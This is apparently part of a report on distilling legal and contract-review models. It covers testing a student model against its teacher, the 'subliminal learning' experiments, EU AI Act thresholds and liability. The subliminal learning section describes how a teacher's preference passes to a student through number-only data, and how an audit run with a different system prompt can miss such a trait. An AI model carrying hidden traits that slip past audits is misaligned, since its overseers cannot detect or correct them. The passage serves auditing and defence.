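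Much of the disagreement disappears once the direct test includes exceptions. Both sides would count the student's failures on the 200 minimal pairs and regard 75% as too low for unsupervised use. The 12 pairs that only the student passed count in its favour under either approach.

The teacher's score of 85% still helps the firm decide what to do next. It is ten points higher than the student's, so better training, a larger student or referral to the teacher might help. If the teacher had also scored 75%, distillation would be a less likely cause of the student's errors, and the firm might need a better teacher or more lawyers.

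Comparing the two models' answers also helps to find their mistakes on contracts that have no answer key, which a direct test would need. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 questions, the teacher and student disagreed on 39, and 20 of those depended on an exception. A lawyer who read only the disagreements would find an exception in about half of them, compared with one in 20 in a random sample. The comparison misses errors that the two models share.

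The remaining dispute is about how complete a direct test can be. A developer may be able to test nearly everything that matters in a student model that answers 12 fixed questions about trust documents. If the model answers any question about any contract, the list of untested abilities will be long, which makes Wang's case for publishing it stronger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

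Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that don't mention them, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they prompt the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes outputs "cat", although the fine-tuning data contain no words.

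Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The preference was weak or absent with too few or too many added weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

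This doesn't settle how common the effect is in commercial models. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service fine-tunes models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on those models.

A preference for wolves is very different from a mistaken reading of contracts. A teacher that treats notice requirements as formalities might pass that tendency on through examples about something else, but these experiments don't test that. They do give a practical reason to test a student with the exact system prompt it will have in use, since an audit with a different prompt could miss a trait.

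An inherited trait is also hard to find by comparing student and teacher, because they share it. Wang's template covers where the student diverges from the teacher, so the statement might omit the trait. A developer can look for it by comparing the student with the same model before distillation. If the two differ on subjects that the training data didn't cover, the teacher may be the source.

### Legal duties in the European Union

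A Distillation Loss Statement is voluntary, and the EU's AI Act is unlikely to require most users of distilled contract models to produce an equivalent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain other media.

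According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risks. Orrick, another law firm, adds in *EU Commission* (2025) that a company above the threshold has duties only for its modification.

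Few distilled legal models will come near that threshold. Suppose a firm takes an existing model with 7 billion parameters and trains it on 5,000 answers from a teacher model, each 2,000 tokens long, going through the set three times. This takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A third of 10²³ operations is about 26,000 times as much.

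The amount of computation used to train a student model is a poor guide to what the model has gained or lost. One of the students trained on summaries of Canadian opinions changed its behaviour substantially after ten examples. A firm could make a model much worse at handling exceptions while using far less computation than the threshold.

A student trained from scratch isn't a modification of an existing model, and it might be too specialised to count as general-purpose. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that the guidelines exclude models trained for a specific task such as transcribing speech, even if their training took as much computation as a general-purpose model's. A student that only answers "yes" or "no" about contract clauses could arguably be excluded for the same reason, but the argument is weaker for one that writes summaries and explanations.

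Other duties depend on how an organisation uses the system. Annex III of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution also count. A company's use of AI to review its own contracts doesn't fall under that entry, whether or not the model is distilled.

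A company can be liable for what its model tells people. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to answer for refunds its chatbot mistakenly offered. A firm that buys a distilled model for contract work can protect itself by requiring the supplier to provide a loss statement and the model's results on exceptions, and to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model.
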